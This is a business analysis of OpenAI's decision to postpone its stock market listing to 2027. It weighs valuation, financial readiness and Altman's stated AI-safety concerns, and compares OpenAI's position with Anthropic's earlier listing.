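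OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, enough to let it delay its listing, but having the money doesn't explain why it would want to. Friar pointed to the money raised in March and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. "We are running our own race," she said, according to Dina's account of the CNBC report. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI did not feel pressure to list, Estrada reports.

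Altman gave AI safety as his reason for the delay in a week when public alarm about AI was growing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calls to slow AI development followed.

Altman said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had to work out what safety would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. He said the company would list when the business was ready and the time was right for society. Garfinkle reports that he also expected the leaders of the main AI companies to meet to discuss safety.

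Safety concerns could delay a listing in several ways. If OpenAI held back a new model because it was dangerous, it might lose revenue, and a listed company would have to defend that decision to shareholders every quarter. Its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but investors could still sell their shares. New laws might also change the business soon after investors bought shares. Altman reportedly told staff in June that progress towards AI that improves itself might be a reason to wait, so he was making this kind of argument before September.

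However, OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing in June, more than two months before Coxon resigned. It also kept expanding its business. The day before the interview, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks, built on its new GPT-6 Astra model, and within days it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic faced the same public alarm, which one of its own researchers had helped to start, but it still listed ten weeks later, after describing the risks in its S-1.

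Altman's condition that society be ready is also hard to test, because he did not say how anyone would know that it was. Garfinkle takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a catastrophic future than their present problems.

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety, though she adds that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. Her chronology is slightly wrong, since she places Friar's August meeting before the June reports. The explanations also came from different people. Unnamed sources cited the valuation and Altman cited safety, so the change does not show that OpenAI replaced one official explanation with another.

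### How the causes fit together

Price is the best-supported reason for the change of plan in June. The account is specific, comes from people who took part in the discussions, and explains why Altman gave up a date he reportedly wanted. SpaceX's fall and OpenAI's losses probably mattered mainly because they lowered the price advisers thought the company could get. The money raised in March allowed Altman to refuse that lower price.

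His silence about price in September is weak evidence against this. US securities rules restrict what a company can say to promote its shares before it publishes an S-1, so telling a magazine that he was waiting for a valuation of $1 trillion would have been legally risky. It would also have annoyed the private investors whom OpenAI was about to ask for more money.

The September decision is harder to explain. By then OpenAI was growing quickly, the Nasdaq was close to a record and the company thought it was worth $1.4 trillion. Altman may have believed that stock market investors would value it at much less, or the finance department may have needed more time to prepare. Concerns about safety may also have made him more cautious, as he said. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Unfinished financial preparation is especially hard to rule out, because a company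 has little reason to publicize it.

### Waiting, or letting Anthropic go first

Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the second company to list can learn from the difficulties of the first. OpenAI can now read Anthropic's S-1 and see which numbers investors reacted to. The SEC usually waits at least 20 business days after declaring a company's registration effective before publishing their correspondence, so OpenAI may be able to read the regulator's questions to Anthropic from mid-December. If the SEC asked how Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies, OpenAI can prepare its own answer.

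A few more months would also give OpenAI time to show that its losses are shrinking relative to revenue, and perhaps for the Fort Worth trial to end. David Yakobovitch, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, told Morningstar that OpenAI's many bets were normal for a start-up, but that companies preparing for an IPO have to control their costs. In 2027, investors will be better able to judge the effect of OpenAI's recent cuts to side projects.

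However, Anthropic has had the first chance to influence how investors judge AI companies. Buyer said that whoever lists first defines "the playing field", including which measures count as success. The other company must then follow that lead or explain why it is different. PitchBook made the same argument before Anthropic filed, warning that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation method it had no part in choosing.

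Investors who have read Anthropic's filing will expect OpenAI to break down its computing commitments in the same detail. They will also compare how much revenue each company earns from its computing, and OpenAI looks worse on that measure. OpenAI can argue that advertising will make its free users valuable, but it will have to persuade investors who have already seen Anthropic come close to breaking even without relying on free users.

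The comparison with Anthropic could still help OpenAI. If investors valued OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic at its 3 December share price, OpenAI would be worth more than the $1 trillion Altman reportedly wants. If Anthropic's share price falls before OpenAI lists, the comparison will hurt instead. Mid-May could be a bad time to list, because Anthropic's insiders may be free to sell large numbers of shares then.

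Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who covers both companies, argued in the summer that a delay would hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. He said it was already under pressure for capital and needed public investors to fund its losses. He was too pessimistic about its immediate needs, because Amazon's early payment in July left it with plenty of cash. But by OpenAI's own forecast, it will use up about $20 billion for every six months it waits in 2027. Private investors have been slow to replace that money, and OpenAI may turn to lenders as well, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic, meanwhile, has almost $250 billion to spend on chips and researchers, and it can use its listed shares to buy other companies.
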